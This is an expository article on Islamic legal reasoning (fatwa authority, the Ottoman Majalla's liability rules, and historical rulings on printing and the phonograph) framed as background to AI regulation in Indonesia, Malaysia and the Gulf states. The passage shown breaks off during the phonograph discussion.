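# Islamic legal reasoning and AI rules in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Gulf states

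## Who issues Islamic rulings, and how they reason

Islamic rulings on technology are opinions by Muslim jurists on whether, and on what terms, believers may use a new invention. Jurists have issued them for about three centuries, on subjects including printing, organ transplants and cryptocurrency, and since 2023 several councils have ruled on artificial intelligence. Over the same years, the governments of Indonesia, Malaysia and the Arab Gulf states have begun to draft or apply their own AI rules. Religious scholars have a public role in all of these countries, but whether their rulings influenced the state's AI rules depends on who issued a ruling, what legal force it had, and whether any official had to consider it.

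### Sharia, fiqh, fatwa, judgment, statute

Muslims understand sharia as God's law, the ideal that jurists try to work out. Fiqh is the human work of deriving rules from the Quran and from hadith, the reports of what the Prophet said and did. The word also covers the resulting body of rules. *Islamic Law, Society and the State*, an introduction to a journal's special issue, points out that people often conflate sharia and fiqh. The difference matters because fiqh can be mistaken. Jurists have always disagreed about fiqh, and over time they settled into schools, each with its own method. Within a school, a qualified jurist could still reason to a ruling that the sources do not state outright. Muslims call this reasoning ijtihad.

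New rulings are usually issued as fatwas, which are reasoned opinions on questions of Islamic law given by a scholar called a mufti. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy (IIFA), a council of jurists from across the Muslim world, listed what a mufti needs in *Iftā* (2006): command of the texts and of the schools' disagreements, knowledge of people's customs and circumstances, and advice from specialists, such as doctors or economists, before he answers. It added that most modern questions are too complex for one scholar and call for a collective fatwa. The Academy held that a fatwa is not legally binding in principle but is religiously binding once its proof is established, so a believer may feel obliged to follow one that no court will enforce.

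Unlike a fatwa, a judge's decision settles a particular dispute and binds the parties. The judge may ask a mufti for an opinion but need not follow it. Statutes come from a third source, the ruler. Quraishi-Landes's *Islamic Law and the Modern State* describes a separation that held for centuries between *siyasa*, the law rulers made, and fiqh, the law scholars articulated. Most Muslim-majority countries have since inherited centralised states on the European pattern, where courts generally apply a rule of fiqh only after some act of the state. Fiqh still gives ordinary statutes religious weight. The IIFA's resolution *Unrestricted Public Interests and their Contemporary Applications* (2004) held that a ruler must act in the people's interest and that people should obey him when he does, so a traffic code can oblige a believer in conscience without a fatwa.

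### Five grades and a starting presumption

Jurists sort acts into five grades, so a fatwa can do more than permit or forbid: obligatory, recommended, permissible, disliked and forbidden. In a primer translated on Suhaib Webb's blog (2024), the Algerian scholar Ibn Badis derives the grades from the kind of command involved. A definitive command to act makes the act obligatory, and a softer one makes it recommended. A definitive command to refrain makes the act forbidden, and a softer one makes it disliked. If there is no command either way, the act is permissible. A council can therefore use the recommended and disliked grades to encourage or discourage a technology without calling anyone a sinner.

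Where the texts are silent, jurists also apply the maxim that things are permissible until evidence shows otherwise, so whoever wants to forbid a new object or transaction carries the burden of proof. In worship, however, the basic rule is prohibition, and a believer needs a text before adding a rite, as *Islamic Legal Maxims and Ḥalāl–Ḥarām* (2026) explains. The fourteenth-century jurist Ibn Taymiyya, in a passage translated in TROID's *The Principle of Permissibility*, grouped buying, selling and leasing with eating and dressing as things people need to do, where revelation teaches good conduct and forbids what corrupts. A new form of lease is therefore presumed lawful, unlike a new form of prayer, and the ruling on an invention can depend heavily on which category a jurist puts it in.

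### From a new thing to a ruling

The Indonesian Ulema Council (MUI), the non-state council that issues Indonesia's best-known national fatwas, has written down its procedure more plainly than most bodies. Under its fatwa guidelines (Majelis Ulama Indonesia, 2012), its fatwa commission must first get a complete picture of the thing in question, including its social and religious effects and the points where it touches a legal norm. The commission may ask experts to write papers for this purpose.

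The commission then looks for an existing answer. If the texts settle the matter, it states the rule. If the schools disagree, it looks for common ground and, failing that, compares their arguments and prefers the stronger. It turns to collective ijtihad, the same reasoning done by a council, only where no recognised jurist has left an opinion.

The main tool at that stage is analogy (*qiyas*), which MUI defines as extending a ruling from a case in the Quran or hadith to a case they do not mention, because both share the same legal cause. Hashish is a standard example. The Quran forbids wine but does not mention hashish, which spread through the Middle East centuries later. A jurist therefore asks why wine is forbidden. If the reason is that it intoxicates, the prohibition also covers hashish as an intoxicant, but if the reason is that it comes from fermented grapes, the prohibition covers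 only wine. Most jurists held that the reason was intoxication, but they could still disagree about whether hashish intoxicates. The Egyptian jurist al-Qarafi, who died in 1285, thought it disordered the mind without intoxicating it as wine does, so he did not apply the fixed punishment for drinking. Ibn Taymiyya considered hashish an intoxicant and applied the punishment.

When no single case fits, jurists turn to legal maxims, which are short general rules drawn from many older rulings. *Legal Maxims (qawāʿid fiqhiyya) in Yūsuf al-Qaraḍāwī's Jurisprudence and Fatwas* (Shaham, 2020) traces them to the period after the schools had formed, when jurists wanted to consolidate a huge mass of opinion for students and practitioners. Shaham's example is "harm must be removed", which rests on a hadith against causing harm or returning it. Maxims can also limit otherwise lawful conduct, as the Yaqeen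 Institute's *Uncovering the Bedrock* illustrates with the rule against initiating harm. Maxims are attractive because they are general, but this is also a weakness. Nearly everyone agrees that harm should be removed, but people disagree about what counts as harm and who should bear the burden of removing it.

Jurists can base a ruling on public benefit (*maslaha*) where the texts neither endorse nor reject the interest at stake. The IIFA's 2004 resolution requires that the benefit be real, general rather than partial, and consistent with the purposes of the law (*maqasid*), and that it not conflict with an interest of equal or greater weight. The purposes are classically the protection of religion, life, mind, lineage and property. Jurists rank the interests that serve these purposes as necessities, needs and improvements, so a threat to life outweighs a gain in convenience.

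Jurists disagree about how far they can rely on the purposes alone. In *Maqāṣid and their Role in Deriving Shariah Rulings* (2007), the IIFA urged jurists to use them on emerging issues but held that, properly applied, they do not override the texts or settled consensus. In *Maqaṣid and the Renewal of Islamic Legal Theory*, Beka (2021) finds that the Mauritanian jurist Abdallah bin Bayyah goes further, extending their role to every chapter of legal theory. A council that gives the purposes more weight can rule more easily on something without precedent, but its rulings are harder for outsiders to predict.

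Blocking the means (*sadd al-dhara'i*) limits the presumption of permissibility by allowing jurists to forbid something lawful in itself because it is likely to lead to something forbidden. Under the test the IIFA adopted in *Sad Dharai (Blocking Means to Evil)* (1995), a means is forbidden, even without bad intent, if it leads to evil certainly or in most cases, or if the likely harm exceeds the benefit. It is allowed if it rarely leads to evil or the benefit is greater. The gap between "rarely" and "in most cases" is wide, and the IIFA conceded that jurists disagree about acts done with apparently sound intentions that people frequently turn to forbidden ends. Many new technologies fall into that gap, so to rule on them jurists must predict how people will behave, which legal training does not make them especially good at.

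Necessity (*darura*) is an exception that jurists apply last. The Arabic study *الإباحة والضرورة* ("Permissibility and Necessity") distinguishes it from ordinary permission because the act remains forbidden in principle and is allowed only while one of the five essential interests is under threat. Under related maxims, the exception extends only as far as the need and does not cancel other people's rights. Al-Mutairi, in *Necessity in Islamic law*, counts compulsion, self-defence and illness among the causes of necessity. For example, a jurist who forbids hashish may allow a surgeon to give it before an amputation, but the permission ends with the operation.

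When MUI's commission follows these steps and still cannot agree, its guidelines call for publishing both views with their arguments and advising believers to take the more cautious course.

### Where the schools part

This is only an outline of Sunni method, and the four Sunni schools weight the steps differently. Malikis and Hanbalis rely heavily on blocking the means, while Shafi'is are more reluctant to forbid a lawful act because of what it might lead to. Hanafis are known for setting aside a strict analogy when it gives a bad result. The Shafi'i school prevails in Indonesia and Malaysia, and the Hanbali school prevails in Saudi Arabia. The Maliki school has a long history in the Emirates.

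Ibadis, who are neither Sunni nor Shia and shape official religious life in Oman, have their own hadith collection and line of jurists, though their tools largely overlap with Sunni ones. Twelver Shia, who are numerous in Bahrain, Kuwait and eastern Saudi Arabia, reject Sunni-style analogy and count reason as a formal source of law. Each Twelver believer chooses a senior jurist, a *marja*, and is religiously bound to follow his fatwas (Iskandar and Sofuoğlu, 2026, *Competing Models of Fatwa Authority*), so a Sunni council's ruling on AI does not bind a Shia user in Manama.

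### The councils and the force of their rulings

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy (IIFA) has the widest membership. According to its own *History of the Academy*, an Islamic summit resolved in 1981 to create it as an organ of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), a bloc of 57 states, with its seat in Jeddah. Under the Academy's statute, each member state nominates one jurist, further members may make up at most a third of the total, and the council decides by majority vote. The secretary-general may issue fatwas on matters already resolved, but a question that is both new and disputed must go to the full council. By the Academy's own count, 20 of 25 sessions were held in the six Gulf monarchies. The OIC's secretary-general, in a foreword to the *IIFA Resolutions* (2024), calls the Academy the "primary reference of jurisprudence" for member states, but no clause of the statute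 obliges a state to adopt the Academy's resolutions.

Indonesia has several competing authorities. Iskandar and Sofuoğlu write that MUI's fatwas influence public debate and policy but have no formal binding status. They are binding within MUI, and once the national body has ruled, its regional branches may only carry the ruling out. Two mass organisations, Nahdlatul Ulama and Muhammadiyah, issue their own opinions. Nahdlatul Ulama's scholars work mainly from the books of the established schools, especially the Shafi'i, while Muhammadiyah's go back to the Quran and hadith without committing to any one school. The three sometimes reach different answers to the same question, and Indonesian Muslims may follow whichever they trust.

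Malaysia is the exception to the rule that fatwas do not bind. Its states have authority over most Islamic matters, and each has a mufti and a fatwa committee. According to *Towards a Sharīʿah-Compliant Framework for AI-Supported Fatwa in Malaysian Hajj Management* (Ab Razak, Nasrul and Abbas, 2026), a state fatwa binds once the state's ruler consents and the government publishes it in the official gazette. Decisions of the national Muzakarah, a conference that deliberates on wider questions, are only advisory until a state adopts them, and the state's position prevails where the two differ. JAKIM, the federal Department of Islamic Development, collects and publishes national decisions but cannot use them to overrule the states.

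Malaysia's *Administration of Islamic Law (Federal Territories) Act 1993*, which covers Kuala Lumpur, Putrajaya and Labuan, makes a mufti's statement a fatwa only once it is published in the gazette. The fatwa then binds every resident Muslim "as a dictate of his religion", unless Islamic law allows a personal departure from it, and the territories' courts must treat it as authoritative. The mufti ordinarily follows the accepted Shafi'i view. If that view would offend the public interest (maslaha), he may follow another Sunni school, and if none of the four schools offers a suitable view, he may use his own judgment.

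The fatwa section of that Act has no step for royal consent. A Mufti Bill for the territories would add one. The government tabled the Bill in July 2024, according to the Islamic Law Blog's *Legislation and Regulation of Islamic Law in Malaysia* (2025). The religious affairs minister told Bernama, in *Fatwas Under Federal Territories Mufti Bill Only Binding On Muslims*, that a fatwa under the Bill also could not conflict with written law. In a judgment reported in the Malayan Law Journal (2025), a Federal Court majority maintained the position that artificial persons, such as companies, cannot profess Islam. On that reasoning, a gazetted fatwa may bind a Muslim programmer but not the company that employs her.

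In the Gulf, the state appoints the scholars who hold religious office. The Saudi king names the members of the Council of Senior Scholars, which the late Grand Mufti, Abdulaziz Al-Sheikh, chaired, as the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Academy News* (2026) recorded on his death. The Council only advises, but a royal decree can turn its advice into law. Its opinions also carry unusual weight in court, because Saudi judges apply fiqh directly where no statute covers a case. The United Arab Emirates set up its Fatwa Council in 2017 as the official source of fatwas, with bin Bayyah as its first chair. Oman's Grand Mufti, also a state appointee, follows the Ibadi tradition. Neither office makes law, so an Emirati or Omani regulator needs a law or decree to impose a duty.

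### How a ruling reaches state law

Besides gazetting, which Malaysia uses, a ruling can enter state law by four main routes. The most complete is codification, in which a government rewrites fiqh as numbered articles. The Ottomans did this with Hanafi rules on obligations in the Majalla, their civil code of 1869 to 1876. The IIFA's statute tasks it with drafting model laws for states to consult when they amend their own. Once a legislature enacts such a rule, judges apply it as state law, and it stays in force even if scholars later change their minds.

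A legislature can instead create a board of scholars and require a regulator or court to consult it. Malaysia's central bank has a board of this kind for Islamic finance, the Shariah Advisory Council. *An analysis of maṣlaḥah based resolutions issued by Bank Negara Malaysia* (2019) examines the resolutions that the council has based on public benefit (*maṣlaḥah*).

Halal certification gives scholars influence through the market, because manufacturers who want the label have to satisfy them. MUI's 2012 guidelines define the certificate as a written fatwa, which the council issues after auditors inspect the product and the fatwa commission approves it. If the state makes the label compulsory, the scholars decide what may be sold as halal, even though no parliament has voted on the fatwa.

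Persuasion is the most common way for Islamic rulings to influence regulation, and the hardest to prove. A minister may quote a fatwa, a drafting committee may invite a scholar, or officials may share the beliefs of the people they govern. Prohibitions on harm and deception are also standard in secular technology codes, so similar wording in a fatwa and a regulation is weak evidence that one led to the other. A citation in the regulation, a record of consultation or a drafter's account is much better evidence.

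## Classical rules on harm, intention and liability

The classical rules on harm begin with a saying of the Prophet: "There should be neither harming (darar) nor reciprocating harm (dirar)." Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century Syrian jurist, included it in his collection of forty essential hadith. In his note to *Hadith 32, 40 Hadith an-Nawawi*, he grades it *hasan*, one step below the soundest grade. One early version omits the Companion who heard the saying, but al-Nawawi held that the saying's several chains of transmission strengthen one another.

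The saying forbids causing harm and also forbids answering it in kind. Kamali's *Legal Maxims and Other Genres of Literature in Islamic Jurisprudence* (2006) gives the example of a man who opens a window that overlooks the women's rooms next door. The neighbour may go to court but may not open a matching window onto the offender's house. Sunnah.global's *There should be no harm or reciprocal harm* explains that lawful retribution is an exception, provided it does not go beyond what the law allows.

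### Removing harm and weighing one harm against another

The Majalla, the Ottoman code of Hanafi rules, opens with 99 maxims in Articles 2 to 100, and writers still cite them by article number. Article 19 gives the hadith as "Injury may not be met by injury" in the *Ottoman Civil Code*, an English version based on C. A. Hooper's translation. Article 921 applies this rule to property. If A destroys B's goods and B destroys A's in return, each owes the other compensation. For the same reason, a person who receives counterfeit money may not pass it on.

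Article 20, "Injury is removed", gives the victim a remedy. For example, a buyer who finds a serious defect in a car may cancel the sale. Under Article 7, long practice does not create a right to harm others, so a household that has always dumped waste in a public passage must stop. Article 31 calls for removing harm "as far as possible". Kamali also treats this as a limit on force, so someone who can stop a thief with a stick may not use a sword.

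Often a person can remove one harm only by causing another. Article 25 forbids removing a harm by causing a similar one, but Article 26 allows a private harm that prevents a public one. The code's example is a ban on an incompetent physician, which takes away his living to protect his patients. Under Articles 27 to 29, people must choose the lesser evil. In an example under Article 902, a hen worth five piastres swallows a pearl worth fifty. The owner of the pearl may take the hen if he pays the five piastres.

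A person who chooses the lesser harm may still have to pay for it. Jurists allow people to pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading, but under Article 919 a person who does so on his own initiative must compensate the owner. He owes nothing if the authorities ordered it. Article 33 treats necessity the same way. A starving man may eat another person's bread, but he must later pay for it.

Article 30 puts repelling an evil ahead of securing a benefit. The thirteenth-century jurist Izz al-Din ibn Abd al-Salam tried to reduce almost the whole law to this idea. Al-Subki later objected that any such reduction would be artificial. Izz al-Din accepted some harm where the benefit clearly outweighed it, so the maxim works best as a rule for close cases.

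Other maxims tie loss to gain. Article 85 restates a hadith often translated as "profit follows responsibility". A man who buys a machine, earns money with it and then returns it as defective may keep the earnings, because he would have borne the loss if the machine had been destroyed while he had it. Under Article 87, a person who enjoys a thing must accept its disadvantages, and under Article 88, burden and benefit are proportionate to each other. These maxims deal mainly with the risk that a thing will be lost or damaged. They do not make an owner liable for all the harm his property causes other people, as the rules on animals show.

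Jurists disagreed about how much legal force maxims have. The commission that drafted the Majalla warned that a judge could not decide a case on maxims without more explicit authority. Kamali explains that a maxim carries more weight if it repeats a text of the Quran or hadith, as Article 19 of the Majalla does. Al-Qarafi gave maxims more force, holding that a decision could be reversed if it contradicted a generally accepted maxim.

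### What intention decides

A person's intention determines whether he has sinned and what punishment he faces, but he can owe compensation for harm he did not intend. The maxim in Article 2, that matters are judged by their purposes, rests on a hadith that actions are valued by their intentions. Kamali notes that intention separates murder from mistaken killing, and theft from taking property innocently.

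Classical jurists graded killings by the killer's intention and the means he used. A killing is intentional if he means to strike the victim and uses something that ordinarily kills. The victim's heirs may demand retaliation, accept blood money or forgive him. A killing is quasi-intentional if he means to strike the victim but uses something that does not ordinarily kill, such as a light stick. He has sinned and blood money is due at a heavier rate, but he does not face retaliation. A killing is accidental if, for example, he aims at a deer and hits a man. The Quran (4:92) still requires an act of expiation, and blood money for the family unless they waive it.

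Because nobody can observe intention, jurists inferred it mainly from the weapon. Under the general rule in Article 68 of the Majalla, the outward proof of a thing stands in for the thing itself in obscure matters. Abu Hanifa, the eighth-century founder of the Hanafi school, treated killing with a heavy stone as quasi-intentional because a stone is not a cutting weapon, but his two leading pupils and most other jurists called it intentional. Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, largely rejected the quasi-intentional category because the Quran mentions only intentional and mistaken killing.

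For accidental killing, the blood money usually falls on the *aqila*, the male relatives or others bound to the killer, who share the cost. People could also create such a tie by contract. In the *Mukhtaṣar al-Qudūrī* (2010), an English edition of an eleventh-century Hanafi manual, a convert may agree with a patron that the patron will inherit from him and pay for his offences. Once the patron has paid, the tie can no longer pass to someone else. The agreement links the patron's right to inherit with his duty to pay, much as the maxims link gain with loss.

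Jurists call liability to compensate for a loss *daman*, and they keep it separate from punishment and sin. Under Article 912 of the Majalla, anyone who destroys another's property must pay for it, whether he meant to or not. Article 913 applies this rule to a man who slips and falls onto someone's goods, and Article 914 applies it to one who destroys a thing in the honest belief that it is his own. Neither has done anything wicked, but both must compensate the owner.

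Intention can still affect compensation by changing a person's legal position. Someone who picks up lost property is a trustee if he means to return it and a usurper if he means to keep it. Under Article 891 a usurper must pay even if the property is destroyed through no fault of his. A trustee generally pays only if he was careless or misused the property.

### Direct and indirect causes

The strict rule applies to direct damage. The Majalla explains the difference between direct and indirect damage with the example of a hanging lamp. If a man cuts the cord and the lamp falls and breaks, the same act has damaged the cord directly, because he cut it, and the lamp indirectly, because the fall broke it.

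Article 92 makes a person who causes harm directly pay for it, "even though not intentionally". Article 93 frees someone who causes harm indirectly from liability "unless he has acted intentionally". Read alone, Article 93 would excuse much carelessness, but for liability Article 924 instead requires the act that led to the loss to be wrongful, meaning that the person had no justification for it. A man who digs a hole in a public road without permission must pay for an animal that falls in, even if he meant no harm.

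Read together, the articles require fault, which can lie in the act or in its purpose. A hunter may lawfully fire his gun, so under Article 923 he owes nothing if the noise frightens an animal and it breaks a leg, but he must pay if he fired to frighten it. Cutting off the water to a neighbour's field is wrongful in itself, so anyone who does it must pay for the dried-up crops, whatever their intention.

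Failing to act can also count as fault. Under Article 928, the owner of a wall that falls on a neighbour's house ordinarily owes nothing, but he must pay if someone had warned him that it was likely to collapse and he had enough time to pull it down. The warning must come from someone the danger affects: a person living in the threatened house, a person with a right of way over a threatened private road, or anyone if the wall stands beside a public highway.

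When a direct doer and an indirect cause both contribute to the damage, Article 90 makes the direct doer liable. Article 89 extends this rule to orders, so a man who destroys property at another's request must pay for it unless the other compelled him. A court judgment can also shift liability back to the indirect cause. If witnesses withdraw their evidence after a judge has relied on it, the judgment stands under Article 80, but the witnesses must pay the value of what the losing party had to give up. The judge made the order, but the witnesses led him to it and he had good reason to trust them.

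Sometimes the law splits the loss. If one man sits on another's robe and the wearer, unaware, stands up and tears it, Article 915 makes the sitter pay half. Each man's movement helped tear the cloth, so the code does not treat the wearer as the sole direct doer.

Twelver Shia jurists use similar categories. Bayynat's *Section 13*, part of a Shia manual, treats a man who splashes water on a road as the cause of the damage when pedestrians slip. The Majalla has a similar case in which a passing animal slips on oil.

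It can be hard to tell which rule fits a case. The Iraq Legal Education Initiative's *The Law of Civil Responsibility* (2018), a draft teaching paper, opens with a careful driver who has a heart attack and crashes into a café. The Majalla's article on the man who slips would make him pay for the café, since his body and car did the damage directly. Under Article 937, however, a rider owes nothing if his animal ignores the bit and he cannot hold it. A jurist has to decide whether the unconscious driver is more like the man who slips or the rider. The man who slips seems the better match, because a car, unlike a horse, has no will.

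### The well in the road

Jurists tested these rules on the case of a well. If a man digs one on his own land and a stranger's animal falls in, he owes nothing, because he was entitled to dig there (Articles 91 and 924). If he digs it in the public highway without permission from the authorities, he pays for the animal. Permission removes the fault on which liability ordinarily rests. The schools differ over a well dug for everyone's benefit, for instance to collect rainwater. In the preferred Shafi'i view, the digger is not liable even without permission if the road is wide enough that the well does not endanger passers-by, whereas under the Hanafi rule he needs permission to avoid liability.

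If a second man drives the animal into the well, he alone pays under Article 90, even if the digger had no permission. The digger acted wrongfully, but the second man chose to complete the harm. If the second man instead pushes a person in, he is the killer. Most jurists would allow retaliation if such a fall would ordinarily kill, while Abu Hanifa treated such a killing as quasi-intentional. If the victim jumps in on purpose, the digger is not liable, because the victim's choice came between the digging and the death.

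The result changes again if nobody pushes the victim. If a passer-by trips over a stone that someone left beside the well and falls in, jurists commonly hold the man who left the stone liable instead of the digger, because they treat leaving the stone as equivalent to pushing. If the passer-by simply walks into an unlawful well in the dark and dies, the digger's group owes blood money. Shafi'is also require expiation from the digger, but Hanafis do not, because they do not regard him as having killed in the full sense.

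Abu Hanifa held that a person who dug a pit was not liable if someone fell in, survived the fall and then starved at the bottom. His pupil Muhammad al-Shaybani held the digger liable because the fall had put food out of the victim's reach. They disagreed about how far causation extends, which neither Article 90 nor Article 93 specifies.

If the digger meant to trap a particular man, the digging becomes a method of killing. Malikis allow retaliation against the digger if that man dies. Hanafis do not, because in their view retaliation requires a direct killing, even when the killer's intention is clear.

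### Damage by animals

An animal can hurt people and destroy property, but it cannot sin or owe compensation. Under Article 94, nobody pays for damage that an animal does of its own accord. Article 929 makes the owner liable for his own conduct if he sees his animal eating someone's crops and does nothing, or if he lets loose a bull that gores or a dog that bites after the neighbours have warned him to tie it up.

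A rider is liable for more because he has more control. On the highway he pays if his animal collides with someone or strikes with its forefeet or head, but not if it kicks with its hind legs or splashes mud (Article 932). IslamWeb's *Ruling on damage caused by a domesticated animal to someone's farm* explains that the person guiding an animal can stop it from treading on something but not from kicking. If its feet trample goods, Article 936 treats the rider as having destroyed them directly, so he pays in every case. If he stops the animal in the road, where he has no right to leave it, he must pay for kicks as well. Shafi'is are stricter and generally hold the person in charge of an animal liable for any damage it does, by day or night.

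When livestock stray into crops, many jurists follow a ruling the Prophet gave after a camel belonging to his Companion al-Bara damaged an orchard. Orchard owners must guard their orchards by day, and animal owners are liable for damage their animals do at night. The rule follows ordinary farming practice, in which owners let their animals graze by day and pen them up after dark.

The schools disagree about liability for damage that animals do at night. Al-Nawawi, in a passage translated under *Hadith 2332M*, reports that Malik made the owner pay for such damage, while al-Shafi'i and his followers made him pay only if he had been negligent in keeping the animals in. The Majalla, following the Hanafis, does not distinguish between day and night and bases liability on whether the owner knew or had been warned. A Shia report in Thaqalayn's *Liability for Animal’s Causing Losses* does distinguish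 between them, and connects the distinction with the Quranic story (21:78) of David and Solomon judging a case of sheep in a field. In that account, Solomon awarded compensation from the flock's milk and wool for the year.

### Damage by children and slaves

A child is not yet an accountable person (*mukallaf*), meaning a sane adult who is answerable to God for his duties. A child who breaks a neighbour's jar has therefore not sinned, but he still owes compensation. Under Article 916 the child pays out of his own property. If he has none, the debt waits until he can pay, and the victim cannot claim from his guardian. If an adult told the child to do it, Hanafi jurists let the child recover the money from that adult, an exception to the usual rule that the person who carries out an order is liable.

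The schools agree that a child does not face retaliation for killing, but that the victim's family is owed blood money. Most treat even a deliberate killing by a child as an accident, so the *aqila* pays. The main Shafi'i view is that a child old enough to understand what he is doing can act deliberately, in which case the heavier blood money is due from his own property.

An adult slave was an accountable person who could sin and, in many cases, face retaliation for murder, but he normally owned nothing and so could not pay compensation. Classical jurists therefore attached the debt to the slave himself. Under the Hanafi rule for injuries to people, the master could hand the slave over to the victim's side or keep him and pay the compensation. For damage to property, the slave could be sold to meet the debt unless the master paid it. A master who had neither ordered nor caused the damage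 could therefore usually limit his loss to the slave's value. If the master chose to pay, Shafi'is similarly limited the amount to the lower of the compensation and the slave's value.

Slavery is now illegal in all the countries discussed here. Saudi Arabia abolished it in 1962 and Oman in 1970. The rules on slaves remain in the legal manuals as the jurists' fullest treatment of an agent who could make his own decisions but could not pay for their results.

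### The Majalla turns fiqh into statute

For centuries judges found these rules in manuals and collections of fatwas, where a single school could offer several answers. By the 1860s the Ottoman Empire had new civil and commercial courts whose members often had no training in fiqh. According to the commission's report, Hanafi opinion had split into so many branches that judges struggled to tell which view to apply. Ottoman courts could not base judgments on European codes, which the sultan had not enacted. Some officials wanted to adopt the French Civil Code outright, and *Re-thinking Mecelle-i Ahkam-ı Adliyye* (2007), a master's thesis at Boğaziçi University, examines their dispute with their opponents.

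A commission under the statesman and jurist Ahmed Cevdet Pasha wrote the Majalla, which has 1,851 articles in sixteen books. Where Hanafi authorities disagreed, the commission often chose the view that suited current needs. For example, Abu Hanifa had allowed a customer who ordered a manufactured article to withdraw from the contract. The commission preferred Abu Yusuf's view that the customer could not withdraw if the article matched the description, because factories were by then building guns and steamships to order. It then obtained the sultan's approval, on the principle that his order settles questions on which jurists differ.

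The Iraq Legal Education Initiative notes that the code left out civil claims for injuries to a person or a reputation, so it did not include the rules on blood money and the *aqila*. Its maxims nevertheless became popular well beyond the territory where the code was in force (Mert 2016).

The Majalla's rules on liability outlasted the Ottoman Empire. The Egyptian jurist Abd al-Razzaq al-Sanhuri prepared an early draft of Iraq's civil code with Munir al-Qadi, who taught the Majalla in Baghdad, and later took the draft Egyptian code as his model. Iraq enacted the code in 1951. French law had influenced other parts of it, but the rules on civil responsibility remained much closer to the Majalla. A judge applying the Majalla first considered whether the defendant had caused the damage directly, rather than looking for fault as the classic French rule required. Jordan's civil code also distinguishes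 direct from indirect harm and concentrates on compensating the victim. Gulf legislators later drew on the same body of rules.

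## Rulings on printing, recorded sound, photography and broadcasting

Jurists approached machines much as they had approached wells and stray animals. They looked for something familiar that the new thing resembled and asked whether the old rule suited it. Few of the best-known cases fit the common claim that jurists forbade each invention at first and permitted it once everyone was using it. Often one scholar forbade a machine and a different scholar permitted it, and sometimes permission came first.

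### The Ottoman press

In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert at the Ottoman court, and his partner Said Efendi to open a press in Istanbul for books in Arabic type. The Grand Mufti, Yenişehirli Abdullah Efendi, had issued a fatwa in their favour. He was asked about a man who could cut the words of dictionaries and of works on logic, philosophy and astronomy into moulds, and press paper on them to make copies. The mufti answered that the man could produce many copies quickly and with little labour, so books would be cheaper and more people would own them. He thought this a great benefit and advised the sultan to permit it, provided that learned men corrected the text first.

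This argument rests on public benefit and hardly uses analogy. Copying books was already lawful, and the mufti treated the press as a faster way to do it. His condition addressed the new risk that a mistake in the mould would appear in every copy. The sultan appointed scholars as proofreaders, and one of them, İshak Efendi, later became grand mufti.

The question put to the mufti mentioned only secular subjects, so he did not need to rule on religious books. The sultan's edict, not the mufti's ruling, excluded works on law, hadith, theology and Quranic commentary. In the older account, which Wilson Quarterly's *The Islamic Word* repeats, the mufti agreed only in part and insisted that scribes go on copying Islamic texts by hand. According to the website History of Information, religious books were excluded to protect Istanbul's scribes, who numbered more than 4,000. Wilson Quarterly's figure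 is perhaps 90,000. The estimates are so far apart that it is hard to say how much the scribes' livelihoods mattered compared with reverence for the texts.

Müteferrika also collected endorsements from sixteen senior scholars and printed them in his first book, a dictionary published in 1729. Dipratu (2024), in *Blessings of the Printed Work*, finds that most of them offered only general praise. Two mentioned the labour that printing saved, and a former judge of Istanbul, Vardarî Mehmed Efendi, suggested that the press was overdue. Dipratu cautions that Müteferrika would probably not have asked so many scholars if all of them had approved of printing.

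The endorsements proved useful in 1730, when rebels deposed the sultan, had the grand vizier executed and forced out the grand mufti. Several endorsers kept or gained high judicial office, and the press continued to operate. In the sixteenth century, by contrast, an Istanbul observatory lost its sponsor when an assassin killed the grand vizier, and the authorities then demolished it because the grand mufti objected on religious grounds.

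Abdullah Efendi also treated the press as an ordinary business. In a second fatwa, a man who had done the printing for two founders claimed a fifth of the profit. The mufti ruled that the man had invested nothing and was owed only wages. *Was the Müteferrika Press a Turkish-Jewish Enterprise?* (Sabev, 2023) connects this fatwa with the Istanbul press.

### Had anyone banned printing?

*Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the usual story that printing was forbidden in the Ottoman Empire before 1727 to a rumour that began in early modern Europe, which Ottoman writers adopted in the nineteenth century and historians made standard in the twentieth. The French traveller André Thevet, who visited the empire in 1549, wrote that Sultan Bayezid II had threatened printers with death in 1483 and that Selim I had confirmed the order in 1515. Historians repeated this for centuries.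 Schwartz argues that European scholars wanted to explain why Ottomans did not print, and that the ban supplied a reason, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023).

Nobody has found either decree. Narrower restrictions may still have existed. The historian John-Paul Ghobrial, cited in *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009), suggests that one early European report reflects limits on non-Muslims printing in the language of their Muslim rulers. Princeton University (2009) notes in a newsletter that Sultan Murad III authorised imports of Arabic printed books in 1588, which is evidence against a general ban.

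Ottoman officials confiscated printed Qurans well into the nineteenth century, partly because European editions were full of errors. An official document of 1872 still described printing and selling Qurans as forbidden. Two years later the state issued its own edition, using lithography, which reproduces a calligrapher's handwriting. Officials lifted the prohibition once they had a process that met the main objections and an edition they controlled.

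The slow adoption of printing in the Ottoman Empire is poor evidence of religious resistance. The mufti had expected people to buy cheap books, but at first there were too few buyers, and Müteferrika's heirs inherited a large unsold stock. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the following century.

### The phonograph in Batavia

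In the 1890s an Arab sayyid, a descendant of the Prophet, toured Java with a phonograph and charged people to hear Quranic verses and Arabic and Malay songs. Sayyid Uthman, a Shafi'i scholar in Batavia (now Jakarta) who also advised the Dutch colonial government, issued a fatwa on the phonograph in 1899. *Islam and the Phonograph* (Snouck Hurgronje, 1915) translates much of it. The questioner asked whether a Muslim could exhibit the machine for money, whether listening to a recorded Quran earned the heavenly reward promised for hearing recitation, and whether a man could listen to a recording of a woman he was not related to.

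Sayyid Uthman permitted Quranic recordings if the audience was Muslim and well behaved and the place was not one of amusement. He forbade them where listeners might mock the words. He held that listening earned no reward, because the sound no longer came from a human mouth and did not meet the rules of recitation. He compared the recording of the woman's song to a mirror, reasoning that a man may hear a strange woman's recorded voice, as he may look at her reflection, if it does not arouse him. In both answers he treated a recording as an image of a voice, less dangerous than live song and less sacred than live recitation.

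A scholar in Singapore took the opposite view of what a recording was. He held that listeners earned the reward, that they should prostrate at the verses that call for it, and that only people in a state of ritual purity should touch the cylinders. He also saw no objection to using a phonograph for the call to prayer. Sayyid Uthman wrote a longer tract rejecting these views.

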